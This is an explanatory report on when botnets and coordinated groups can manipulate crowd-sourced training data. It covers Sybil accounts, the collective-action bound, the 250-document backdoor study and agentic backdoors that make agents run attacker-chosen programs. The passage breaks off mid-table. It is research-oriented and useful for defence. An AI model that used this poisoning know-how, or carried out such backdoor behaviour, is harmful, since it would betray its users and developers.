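# Botnet manipulation of crowd-sourced machine learning data: when it is feasible and how large an attacker must be

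## The question and the basic concepts

Botnet manipulation of crowd-sourced machine learning data is the use of automated accounts, run by one operator, to change what a model learns from data the public supplies. Language models train on web pages that anyone may write or comment on, recommender systems on ratings, spam filters on incoming mail, and phone keyboards on what their owners type. "Crowd-sourced data" here means all such data, whether or not the contributors know that a model will train on it. A "contribution" is one item that an account supplies, such as a comment, edit, vote or rating.

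If several thousand people set out to lower a film's rating, or to repeat one claim across the web, the outputs of a model trained on their contributions will probably change. Can one person with enough automated accounts change them just as much, and how many accounts and contributions would that take?

### How public contributions become training data

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained in several stages. The first stage, *pretraining*, uses by far the most data and teaches the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The researchers' guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a main source of this text is Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation that archives billions of web pages. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers extract plain text from the pages, give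 extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books, and remove duplicate addresses and documents, so a thousand identical copies of a page may be reduced to one.

Most companies keep the exact mixture of their training data private, but Dolma 3, an open collection, gives a rough idea of the proportions. Common Crawl supplies 97% of its available documents and Wikipedia 0.067%, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). An attacker who wants to reach most of the training text therefore has to reach the open web, and comment sections are one way to do so. A planted comment enters the training set only if the website accepts it, the crawler captures it, and the developer's filters let it through. The chance that all three happen is the *inclusion probability*. If it were one in a hundred, an attacker who needed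 100 comments in the training set would have to plant about 10,000.

*Fine-tuning* continues a model's training on smaller, selected data, such as questions paired with good answers. *Preference tuning* is fine-tuning on judgements of which answers are better. In its best-known form, developers train a second model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the data for these later stages as small and high-quality, and notes that developers may deliberately gather it from many people. Each contribution is a much larger share of this data than a web page is of pretraining data. Chatbot users also supply training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*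 (2025), a Stanford study of six US developers' privacy policies, found that all six appear to train on their users' chats by default.

Some developers never collect the data itself. In *federated learning*, each phone trains a copy of the model on its owner's data and sends back only the resulting changes, which a server combines into one model. The contribution in this case is that set of changes, called a model update. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives Google's Gboard keyboard as an example.

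In *retrieval*, a chatbot looks up web pages when a user asks a question and passes their text to the model along with the question. This isn't training, because the pages affect the answer without changing the model. The distinction complicates the evidence, since a chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have learned it in training or just retrieved it. A retrieved claim disappears once the search no longer finds it, but a claim learned in training can persist after the original page is gone, until the developer retrains or replaces the model. If a claim first appeared online after the developer had stopped collecting training data, retrieval is the more likely explanation.

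### Data poisoning and botnets

*Data poisoning* means supplying training data to change what a model learns. The first known attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in the real world but list several cases of it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that kept learning from the people who talked to it, and withdrew it in less than a day after users had corrupted it. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to make Gmail's spam filter let their other mail through. Both systems updated themselves continuously, so the attackers did not have to wait for a new model. The volume of email suggests that the Gmail attack was automated, as a botnet attack would be, whereas Tay's attackers were a crowd of people.

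In computer security, a *botnet* is usually a network of computers that criminals have infected and manage remotely, as NIST's glossary entry *Botnet* defines it. Here the word means any set of automated accounts or devices that one operator runs, infected or not. Research on social media uses the word similarly. The survey *Social Media Identity Deception Detection* (2021) defines a social botnet as a collection of bots under the control of one human "botmaster".

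A real botnet of this kind can be fairly large even if its operators are careless. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes "fox8", a set of 1,140 Twitter accounts that linked to the same three suspicious websites and probably used ChatGPT to write their posts. The researchers found it by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model", which some of the accounts had posted by accident.

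Language models have since become much better at running such accounts. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, project that a single adversary could operate thousands of AI personas, each with a persistent identity and its own tone. As of October 2026, Schroeder, Badji and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, saw no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. But manipulating crowd-sourced data does not require full autonomy, because one person directing a thousand fairly simple accounts is enough.

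Botnets' poor record at persuading people does not show that they would also fail to manipulate training data. In the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter operation, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Propaganda fails if few people see it, but a crawler can collect a comment that nobody has read.

### What an attacker may want to change

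How large an attacker must be depends first on the goal. A *backdoor* is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues built one that made models produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). A *targeted change* needs no trigger and alters what the model says or does about one subject or item. For example, Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, using pairs such as Citroën and Renault. An *overall shift* changes the model's quality or behaviour across most inputs.

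These goals meet very different amounts of resistance from honest data. A backdoor's trigger is chosen to be rare in normal use, so the training set contains hardly any honest text that could counteract the attacker's examples. A car maker appears in reviews, news reports and forum posts, and the attacker's claims have to compete with all of them. An attacker who wants an overall shift in the model has to compete with nearly the whole training set. Vassilev and colleagues report that in federated learning, attacks that degrade the whole model usually require control of a large percentage of the devices. This ranking doesn't always hold, because a targeted change about a village or a little-known company may meet almost as little resistance as a backdoor.

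These attacks also differ in how easily developers can detect them. An overall shift shows up in the accuracy scores that developers routinely check. A backdoor can pass the usual tests because the testers do not know the trigger. But it does nothing until somebody puts the trigger into the model's input, so it is poorly suited to swaying millions of ordinary users. For that, an attacker needs a targeted change and has to counter the honest data about the subject.

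### Measuring the size of an attacker

Researchers measure an attacker's size in accounts, in contributions, or as a share of all the data, and the same attack can look trivial or hopeless depending on the measure. The number of accounts equals the number of contributions in a vote with one ballot per account, but not in a comment section, where one account may post hundreds of times. The *required count* is the number of contributions needed to produce a given effect, and the *required share* is that number as a fraction of all contributions.

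Li and colleagues note that work on federated learning usually states the attacker's size as a percentage of participants. Studies of pretraining also used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained used 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length they planted. Few attackers could plant that many. In their experiments, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the model's size. A larger training set is safer only if the attacker needs a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of documents.

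### An example with ratings

Suppose that a website rates films from 1 to 5 and that 1,000 honest users have given one film an average of 3.0. An operator wants to raise it to 3.5 with false ratings of 5. Let *n* be the number of honest ratings, *m* their mean and *t* the target. The number of false ratings is then

*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) / (5 − *t*),

which comes to 1,000 × 0.5 / 1.5, or about 333. For a film with only 30 honest ratings the answer is 10. The required share is the same in both cases, a quarter of all ratings, because *n* cancels out when *k* is divided by the new total. The required count differs by a factor of 33. An operator with a dozen accounts can do nothing noticeable to the popular film and can do as they please with the obscure one.

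The site could instead show the median, which is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted. If the 1,000 honest ratings are 300 twos, 400 threes and 300 fours, the 333 false fives that raised the mean by half a point leave the median at 3. Since no honest user gave a 5, the operator can make the median 5 only by outnumbering the honest users.

| Honest ratings (mean 3.0, no fives) | False fives for a mean of 3.5 | False fives for a mean of 4.5 | False fives for a median of 5 |
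|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 333 | 3,000 | 1,001 |
| 30 | 10 | 90 | 31 |

The median is safer than the mean only while false ratings are a minority. Once they are a majority, it fails completely. It takes 1,001 false ratings to raise the median to a perfect 5, whereas raising the mean to 4.5 takes 3,000, and no number of false ratings can raise the mean to 5.

So the required size depends on how much honest data bears on the target and how the system combines honest and false data. Some real systems come close to the arithmetic above. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) explains that the original method of federated learning takes a weighted average of the updates from all devices, with more weight for devices that hold more data. A language model does not simply average its training texts, and the backdoor result shows that estimates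 based on the attacker's share of the data can be badly wrong, so the required size for language models can only be found by experiment.

### One person with many voices

The 333 false ratings have the same effect on the site's mean whether they come from 333 fans of the director or from one person with 333 accounts. False identities controlled by one actor are called *Sybil accounts*. The name comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), a short Microsoft Research paper about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers cooperate without a central manager.

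Such networks protect themselves by giving the same task to several participants, on the assumption that most are honest. This fails if one attacker is posing as all of them. Douceur argued that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network cannot in practice rule this out. The only direct way for two strangers to prove that they are distinct is to perform a task that one of them could not perform alone, such as solving two demanding puzzles at once. But an attacker with 100 times the minimum resources of a participant can pass as 100 participants. If the network tests newcomers one after another instead of all together, even a weak attacker can pass as any number of participants, because it can reuse the same machine for each test. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones does not solve the problem, because enough false members can vouch for any number of others.

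If a system can withstand a fraction φ of false identities, and each dishonest participant can present *g* of them, then it can withstand only a fraction φ/*g* of dishonest participants. For example, a network that tolerates 30% false identities would tolerate dishonesty in only 0.3% of its real members if each dishonest member presented 100 identities. Werthenbach and Pouwelse observe that in a vote, an attacker who can create identities freely can outnumber the honest voters.

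False identities also make a crowd's judgements less independent. The average judgement of a crowd can beat an expert's, but only if the members judge independently, so that their errors partly cancel. The honest users in the example disagreed with one another, while the false ratings were all fives. Such uniformity can also make an attack easier to detect. When Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested a defence that looks for suspiciously similar model updates, attackers with fewer Sybils succeeded more often.

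Douceur's impossibility argument applies only partly to a rating site or a chatbot company, because the owner could act as the central authority and demand a phone number, a payment or an identity document. In practice many companies ask for little, and accounts can be cheap. One research team bought 1,000 Twitter accounts for $57. Such companies can make Sybil attacks more expensive by adding checks, but the checks also inconvenience honest users. Text crawled from the open web is a harder case, since whoever trains on it usually cannot tell how many people wrote it.

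## How many people acting together can change a model

Judging whether a botnet can match a crowd requires knowing what a crowd can do. People already work together to steer algorithms. Some Twitter users, for example, shared screenshots of harmful posts instead of the posts themselves so that the site's ranking algorithm would not promote them. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) developed a mathematical theory of such efforts. They had in mind gig workers, whose prospects depend on how a platform's models rank and classify them. They asked what fraction of the workers would have to change their data together to change the model.

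### A bound on the group's success

The theory concerns a firm that trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. Each user supplies one data point, with an input (such as a résumé) and a label (such as the job it suits). A fraction *α* of the users form a group and change their data in an agreed way. The firm then trains on the group's data mixed with everyone else's.

The group's usual aim is to "plant a signal". Members add a pattern to their inputs, such as an unusual character in a résumé or an invisible watermark in a video, and give those inputs the label they want, called the target label. They hope that the trained model will then give the target label to any input with the pattern. Technically this is a backdoor, although here the people who plant the trigger also plan to use it, in their own résumés. The success rate *S*(*α*) is the chance that the model assigns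 the target label to an ordinary input, picked at random, once somebody has added the pattern to it. Hardt and colleagues proved that

*S*(*α*) ≥ 1 − ((1 − *α*) / *α*) × *Δ* × *ξ* − *ε* / (1 − *ε*).

The three Greek letters on the right, other than *α*, have the following meanings:

- *ξ* (xi) is how common the pattern already is. At most a fraction *ξ* of honest inputs contain it.
- *Δ* (delta) is how strongly honest data contradicts the target label. For each possible input with the pattern, take the probability of its most common honest label and subtract the probability of the target label. *Δ* is the largest such difference. It is 0 if the target is already the most common label for all these inputs, and 1 if honest data always gives one of them some other label.
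- *ε* (epsilon) is how far the classifier is from the best possible one. A classifier with *ε* = 0 always picks the label that is most probable in its training data. Otherwise, its choices would be the best ones for some slightly different data, and *ε* limits how different. No event's probability may differ by more than *ε* between the two.

In the middle term, (1 − *α*) / *α* is the number of honest users for each member of the group. Multiplying by *ξ* gives the number of honest inputs with the pattern for each of the group's inputs, and *Δ* reduces that number if some honest labels agree with the target. An optimal classifier predicts the most common label for each input, so the group loses only on inputs where honest data with the pattern outweighs its own.

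Suppose that the classifier is optimal (*ε* = 0), that honest data contradicts the target label completely (*Δ* = 1), and that 0.1% of honest inputs contain the pattern. If 1% of users join the group, there are 99 honest users per member, so about one honest input contains the pattern for every ten inputs from the group. The group can then fail at most about 10% of the time. If 10% of honest inputs contain the pattern, the group needs half of all users for the same guarantee, because keeping that one-to-ten ratio requires one member for every honest user.

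Hardt and colleagues call the smallest share that achieves a chosen success rate the *critical mass*, which is the required share under another name. Rearranging the bound gives a share that is always enough for a success rate *S*:

*α* = *Δξ* / (1 − *S* − *ε* / (1 − *ε*) + *Δξ*).

| Honest inputs that contain the pattern | Share of users that guarantees 90% success | Share needed if honest examples are evenly spread |
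|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | just over 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 0.1% |
| 1% | 9% | about 1% |
| 10% | 50% | about 9% |

The last column is there because the bound allows for the worst case, in which the honest examples of the pattern all fall within one narrow kind of input and outnumber the group's examples there. If the honest examples are spread over the same kinds of input as the group's, the group only has to outnumber them. This resembles the film site that shows a median, except that the botnet operator there had to outnumber all the honest users, while a group planting a signal has to outnumber only those whose data contains the pattern. Small groups can therefore do better than the bound guarantees, though not reliably.

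The group must be larger to have the same guarantee if the classifier is imperfect. With *ε* at 5%, the group needs about 2% of users instead of 1% for the rare pattern, and 68% instead of half for the common one.

The bound quantifies the difference between a backdoor and a targeted change. *ξ* is tiny for a backdoor's rare trigger, but for the name of a well-known car maker it is the share of honest data that mentions the name. For a pattern that never occurs in honest data, the formula gives a critical mass of zero, because the theory treats the data as a complete distribution instead of a limited sample. In practice, a model has to see some examples to learn anything. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) gives bounds for a finite training set, and a group can compute them from its members' pooled data and the total number of users.

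### When the group cannot choose the label

Members can easily add a character to their résumés, but the firm may decide the label. In that case, members add the pattern only if their data already carries the target label, and otherwise change nothing. Success then also depends on *p*, the lowest probability with which honest data gives the target label to any input. For an optimal classifier, a share of ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × *ξ* / (1 − *S*) is enough. If the pattern appears in 0.1% of honest data (*ξ* = 0.001) and the goal is 90% success (*S* = 0.9), that share is 1% of users when *p* is one half, 9% when it is a tenth, and nearly everyone when it is a hundredth. Success is harder when other features of the input already make a different label almost certain.

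A group may also want the model to ignore a feature, such as the length of a video. The share of users it needs depends on how much that feature helps to predict the label. If knowing the feature shifts the label probabilities by an average of 1 percentage point, 17% of users are enough for 90% success.

Hardt and colleagues use a different calculation for a change to the whole model. Suppose the group wants a particular version of the model. At that version, honest data pulls the model away with an average strength *h*, and the group's data can pull back with strength *c*. The group can hold the model in place if it supplies a share *h* / (*c* + *h*) of the data. This is half of the data if both pull equally hard, and a tenth if each of the group's data points pulls nine times as hard as an honest one. The result applies to convex models, a mathematically simple class that excludes neural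 networks. They proved something similar for neural networks, but only if the group can see the model during training and adjust its data at every step. Participants in federated learning can do that, but ordinary users of a website cannot.

### The résumé experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a platform for freelancers. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on 25,000 of the résumés to tag each one with up to ten labels from the IT sector, and kept the rest for testing. The group's pattern was a small dash, a character not otherwise used in the résumés, inserted every 20 words. After training, the researchers added the dash to all the test résumés and counted how often the model predicted the target label. They repeated this in more than 2,000 training runs with groups of different sizes and three target labels: database administrator, web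 developer and software developer.

When the group could change both text and labels, it consistently controlled the model's predictions by altering well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When it could change only the text, it had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label. Depending on how common the label was, that was 1%, 2% or 5% of the whole dataset, or about 250 to 1,250 résumés. Even then, the target label reliably appeared among the model's predictions but not in first place.

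The researchers suspected that the labels in the honest data were too close to certain, which made *p* too small. When they replaced a random fraction of the training labels with random ones, the text-only group became much better at controlling the top prediction. Two more results fit the theory. Groups did worse when the researchers stopped training early, which leaves the model further from optimal. The spacing of the dash hardly mattered, presumably because a character that nobody else uses is equally rare at any spacing.

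These results suggest that 1% is more than a group needs for a rare pattern, but they come from one task and a fairly small dataset. Because the training set always held about 25,000 résumés, they also don't show whether the group needed 0.5% of the data or a fixed 125 examples. In a dataset a thousand times larger, 0.5% would be 125,000 résumés. Hardt and colleagues cite an earlier theoretical result, by Manoj and Blum, that a fixed number of examples can create a backdoor in a two-way classifier if the model has enough capacity to memorise them. The 250-document finding for language models also suggests that a fixed number can be enough.

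### Mistakes and rival groups

The original theory assumes that every member follows the instructions. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, repeated the résumé experiment with 20,000 training résumés and members who made mistakes. Some inserted the wrong character, and others put the right one in the wrong places. A group of 0.5% that made no mistakes succeeded almost every time. When many members got both the character and the label wrong, the group's success rate fell below 60%. Mistakes in the text alone lowered the success rate much less for groups of this size or larger.

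In one comparison, a group of 0.25% in which a tenth of the members erred did better than a group of 0.5% in which 40% did. In this dataset the smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and the larger one about 60. The larger group's faulty résumés must therefore have done active harm, since otherwise its 60 correct ones should have beaten 45. Karan and colleagues extend the bound with a term that explains how this can happen. Members' mistakes count against the group in the same way as honest data, to the extent that they look like the pattern and carry other labels. (They also write the *ε* term of the original bound differently, but the two versions are identical for an optimal classifier.)

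Misunderstandings like these are much less of a problem for a program that runs a thousand accounts than for a crowd of volunteers, but another group with its own goal can interfere with either. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025), two groups that would each have succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could fall to about 25% when both acted at once. This happened even to two groups that had chosen different characters and different labels. The software that splits text into tokens treated both characters as the same one, so the groups were in effect attaching different labels to the same character. One of them then needed nearly twice as many members as the other to succeed.

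Groups do not always clash. Two groups that used different patterns for the same label lost hardly anything, and in one test with more ordinary characters, a second group with a different target helped the first when both were small. A group usually can't predict how another will affect it, because it doesn't know how the model represents its pattern or who else is planting one. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) works out how the groups' sizes and the agreement between their goals affect success. The follow-up, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), gives bounds that a group can compute while knowing only part of what the others are doing. The bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data.

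### Training that protects privacy

Training with *differential privacy* can raise the critical mass, even if a firm uses it for other reasons. Differential privacy guarantees that the finished model would have been nearly the same if any one record had been left out. In the most common method, the training program calculates how each example would change the model, shrinks that change if it exceeds a set maximum, and adds random noise to the total. The shrinking limits how much any one of the group's examples can change the model, and the noise obscures the direction of that change.

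In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) simulated collective action under this kind of training on four datasets: the résumés, handwritten digits, small photographs of objects, and records of bank customers. On all four, stronger privacy meant a group had to be larger to achieve near-perfect success. It also made the firm's models less accurate. Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm cannot use privacy to keep out collectives without making its model uncompetitive.

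The method gives only partial protection against false accounts because it limits the influence of each record separately. An operator with a thousand accounts contributes a thousand records, and the training program cannot link them to one another.

### The mathematics counts data

Each person in the theory supplies one data point, so *α* can be read as a share of people or as a share of data. The proofs use only the share of data, so 125 altered résumés count the same whether they come from 125 freelancers or from one person, as the false film ratings did. Hardt and colleagues' examples of users influencing platforms include people who created bots to influence a crowd-sourced navigation system.

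The number of people needed must be adjusted when converting it to bots, because a freelancer who joins the group replaces an honest résumé with an altered one, while a false account only adds to the total. Among 25,000 freelancers, a group reaches 1% of the data by recruiting 250 of them, while an operator needs 253 false accounts. This difference is small, but it grows with the required share. To control half of the data, the group must recruit 12,500 people, while the operator must create 25,000 accounts.

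On the other hand, people have to be persuaded to join the crowd. Hardt and colleagues apply the free-rider problem from economics, in which people who stay out of a group may still enjoy some of what it achieves. Suppose that the burden of taking part equals a fifth of what complete success would be worth to a person, and that outsiders get half of the benefit anyway. Joining is then worthwhile only if the group already succeeds more than 40% of the time, so somebody has to persuade the first members to join at a loss. An operator who can pay for the accounts doesn't have to persuade anyone.

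### Poison Fountain and the Reddit campaign

In 2026, people began organising openly to damage language models. The Poison Fountain project, launched in January, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism reported that the project's members work for major US AI companies, citing an anonymous source who spoke to The Register. Briefly's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* quotes The Register's explanation that the 250-document study, which Anthropic published in October 2025, inspired the project.

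That study gives Poison Fountain less support than its members may think, because it tested a backdoor and Poison Fountain wants to shift a model's overall behavior. The collective-action bound doesn't show that a small group could do this either. If every input counts as having the pattern, *ξ* is 1, and the bound guarantees 90% success only if the group supplies 91% of the data. Making a model slightly worse would take less than that, but the 250-document result doesn't show that a few hundred pages would be enough.

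The other campaign is a Reddit group that posts false stories in the hope that AI systems will repeat them. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison, but a Reddit spokesperson quoted in the article calls it r/poisonai, which is probably the correct name. AdNews reported that the group had 46,000 followers in August, seven months after its creation. Following a group takes one click, so the follower count is a poor measure of how many people have posted anything.

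In the group's best-known success, DuckDuckGo, a search engine that shows AI-written summaries, falsely confirmed Donald Trump's death to users who asked whether the president was dead. One of the group's posts had announced that Trump died of rabies on June 7, 2026, after a bite from Vice President JD Vance, who had supposedly died two days earlier at the age of 205. The Swiss journalist Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, described the incident as deliberate sabotage by Reddit users who wanted to draw attention to AI's problems. By August, DuckDuckGo appeared to have corrected the answer. Reddit took no action against the group because it regards the posts as obvious satire.

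The timing makes it much more likely that DuckDuckGo's language model retrieved the story than that it was trained on it, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* appeared on June 26, only 19 days after the supposed death, and treats the episode as a fault of AI-powered search. The incident also doesn't show that producing such an answer takes a crowd of 46,000, because a few posts, or even one, might have been enough.

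Neither campaign is known to have changed a trained model. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes less reliable models as a future possibility. In AdNews, Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, calls poisoning attacks "pretty effective", but the article's only example is the DuckDuckGo summary.

If all 46,000 followers of the Reddit group each wrote one post of about 200 tokens, and every post survived collection and filtering, they would contribute about 9.2 million tokens. That is about 0.004% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 250-document study, far too little to compete with honest text in general. But on a subject that hardly anyone else writes about, 46,000 posts could be most of a model's training text. Trump is a poor choice of subject because honest text about the president is plentiful and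 keeps appearing. One way to look for an effect would be to ask a model trained after June 2026, with web search switched off, how Trump died.

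## Planting a hidden trigger with 250 documents

The study that inspired Poison Fountain, by Souly and colleagues, was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They fixed the number of poisoned documents, rather than the attacker's share of the data, as the models and their training sets grew.

### The experiment

They trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using a computing budget efficiently. Because this gave larger models more text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions into the training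 data for each combination of model size and dataset, and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers gave each model 300 excerpts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote next. A perplexity of 50 means that each token is about as hard to guess as a choice among 50 equally likely ones. If the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly broken.

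With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size. With 100 it failed in all of them. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, a very different share of each training set:

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Average distance between poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens |
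| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens |

The results varied somewhat with model size. Charts that Anthropic published with the study show that 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 to 500 in the others. With 500 documents, the increases were similar in all four sizes. In the two largest models, the gibberish began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with only 100 may have stopped just short of the threshold.

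### Why the number could matter more than the share

The most likely reason is that the trigger is rare, so the model learns nothing about what should follow it from a billion more tokens about other things. This explanation is an inference from the collective-action bound, and Souly and colleagues did not test it. It is also incomplete, because training on other text changes the same parameters and could gradually erase what the model has learned about the trigger.

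One of two hypotheses Souly and colleagues suggest is that larger models learn more from each example, which would make up for the greater amount of honest text. Their main comparison cannot separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, because the two grew together. The extra runs with the two smaller models can, but only over a fourfold range of data. In those runs, the gibberish began after roughly the same number of poisoned documents whether the model was trained on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount or twice that amount.

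Souly and colleagues also suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate parameter adjustments to learn the backdoor. Training adjusts the parameters once per batch of examples, so several poisoned examples in one batch would be partly wasted. In a later experiment, models did need more poisoned examples when the researchers packed them densely into batches. An attacker's documents would rarely be so concentrated in practice.

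Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, looked for a mechanism in a model small enough to solve exactly. The model is one artificial neuron that sorts inputs into two classes, and the attacker adds a trigger of adjustable strength to a fraction of the training inputs. If the neuron can only weigh the features it starts with, an attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 must make the trigger ten times stronger. If the neuron can learn a new feature, it becomes a detector for the trigger, and the same cut requires a trigger only about three times stronger. The same difference appeared in small image-recognition networks.

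Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism behind the 250-document result, but it explains only part of that result. Their formulas help explain why the share of the data an attacker needs can be small. For a trigger of fixed strength, however, that share stays constant as the dataset grows, so the formulas don't explain why it can keep shrinking.

### Switching languages and obeying harmful requests

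Because gibberish is about the simplest behaviour a trigger could produce, Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. To avoid training from scratch, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had saved copies at many stages. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the share.

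They also poisoned copies of Pythia from three stages of its training. The latest copy had been trained on four times as much clean text as the earliest, but it was no harder to poison. Each batch consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the attack took about four batches, or some 4,100 examples, which is about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough to make a model produce gibberish. Packing the poisoned examples so densely may account for some of the difference. The required count stayed constant when the amount of clean data changed, but it can be quite different for another behaviour or training method.

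Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They mixed the poisoned examples into datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula that fits the results well is

*S* = 0.86 × *n*^(−*q*), with *q* = 0.86^*k*,

where *S* is the success rate, *n* the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 30 poisoned examples succeed about 80% of the time in a dataset of 1,000 and 76% of the time in a dataset of 100,000. The honest data does dilute the attack, but extremely weakly. (Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.)

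The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German when it saw a trigger. Reaching 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. But the number needed depended heavily on the learning rate, which determines how far each adjustment moves the model's parameters. In the smallest dataset, a learning rate 16 times higher reduced it from 90 to 20. An attacker usually doesn't know the learning rate, so can't work out in advance how many examples are needed.

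Fine-tuning data is harder for an attacker to reach than the web, although contractors write some of it and chatbot users supply upvotes and downvotes for preference tuning. Souly and colleagues note that there is less research on how practical it is to poison fine-tuning data than on how practical it is to poison training data through web pages.

### Whether the backdoor lasts

Further training on clean text can also weaken a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models this way, the trigger worked less and less often. In one run, each doubling of the amount of clean training lowered the success rate by about the same amount. The speed of the decline also depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they had too few cases to find a rule. In the Llama experiment, they put all the poisoned examples first, then 100,000 clean ones, and the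 backdoor almost disappeared.

This gives a developer limited help, because poisoned web pages are normally scattered throughout the training set and the model keeps training on new ones until the end.

Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked faster. Souly and colleagues trained the models that switched to German on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for the safety training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests. About 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 reduced it to nearly zero in Pythia. The examples didn't contain the trigger, so a developer could do this without knowing the trigger. But the developer would have to train against the right behaviour, which is likely for harmful answers and less likely for something nobody has thought of.

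These tests all used fairly simple behaviours. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous one in agents, which are models that do tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned only this pretraining data. They then turned the models into agents in three rounds of clean training, and found that the behaviour survived.

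When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, the largest agent ran the attacker's command on 92.0% of test prompts after the first clean round and on 92.7% after the last. The agent had 32 attempts at each prompt, and one harmful command counted as a success. The trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could occur naturally on the victim's computer. When the trigger was a rare string in the text the agent had to read, the success rate after the last round was only 10.5%.

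The attack became more effective as the models grew. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. Graf and colleagues observed the opposite for a targeted change, a planted preference for one company over another. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the preference, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. One possible reason for the difference is that the clean training data never contained the backdoor's trigger, whereas training a model to answer ordinary questions can also change how it compares two companies.

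### Harder behaviours and larger models

The agent experiment shows that 250 documents are unlikely to be enough for every backdoor. A share of 0.1% was 100 million tokens, or about 500,000 of Hu and colleagues' short documents. They then reduced the dose for the largest model, using the rare string as the trigger:

| Poisoned documents | Share of the data | Prompts on which the agent ran the command |
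|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| about 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |

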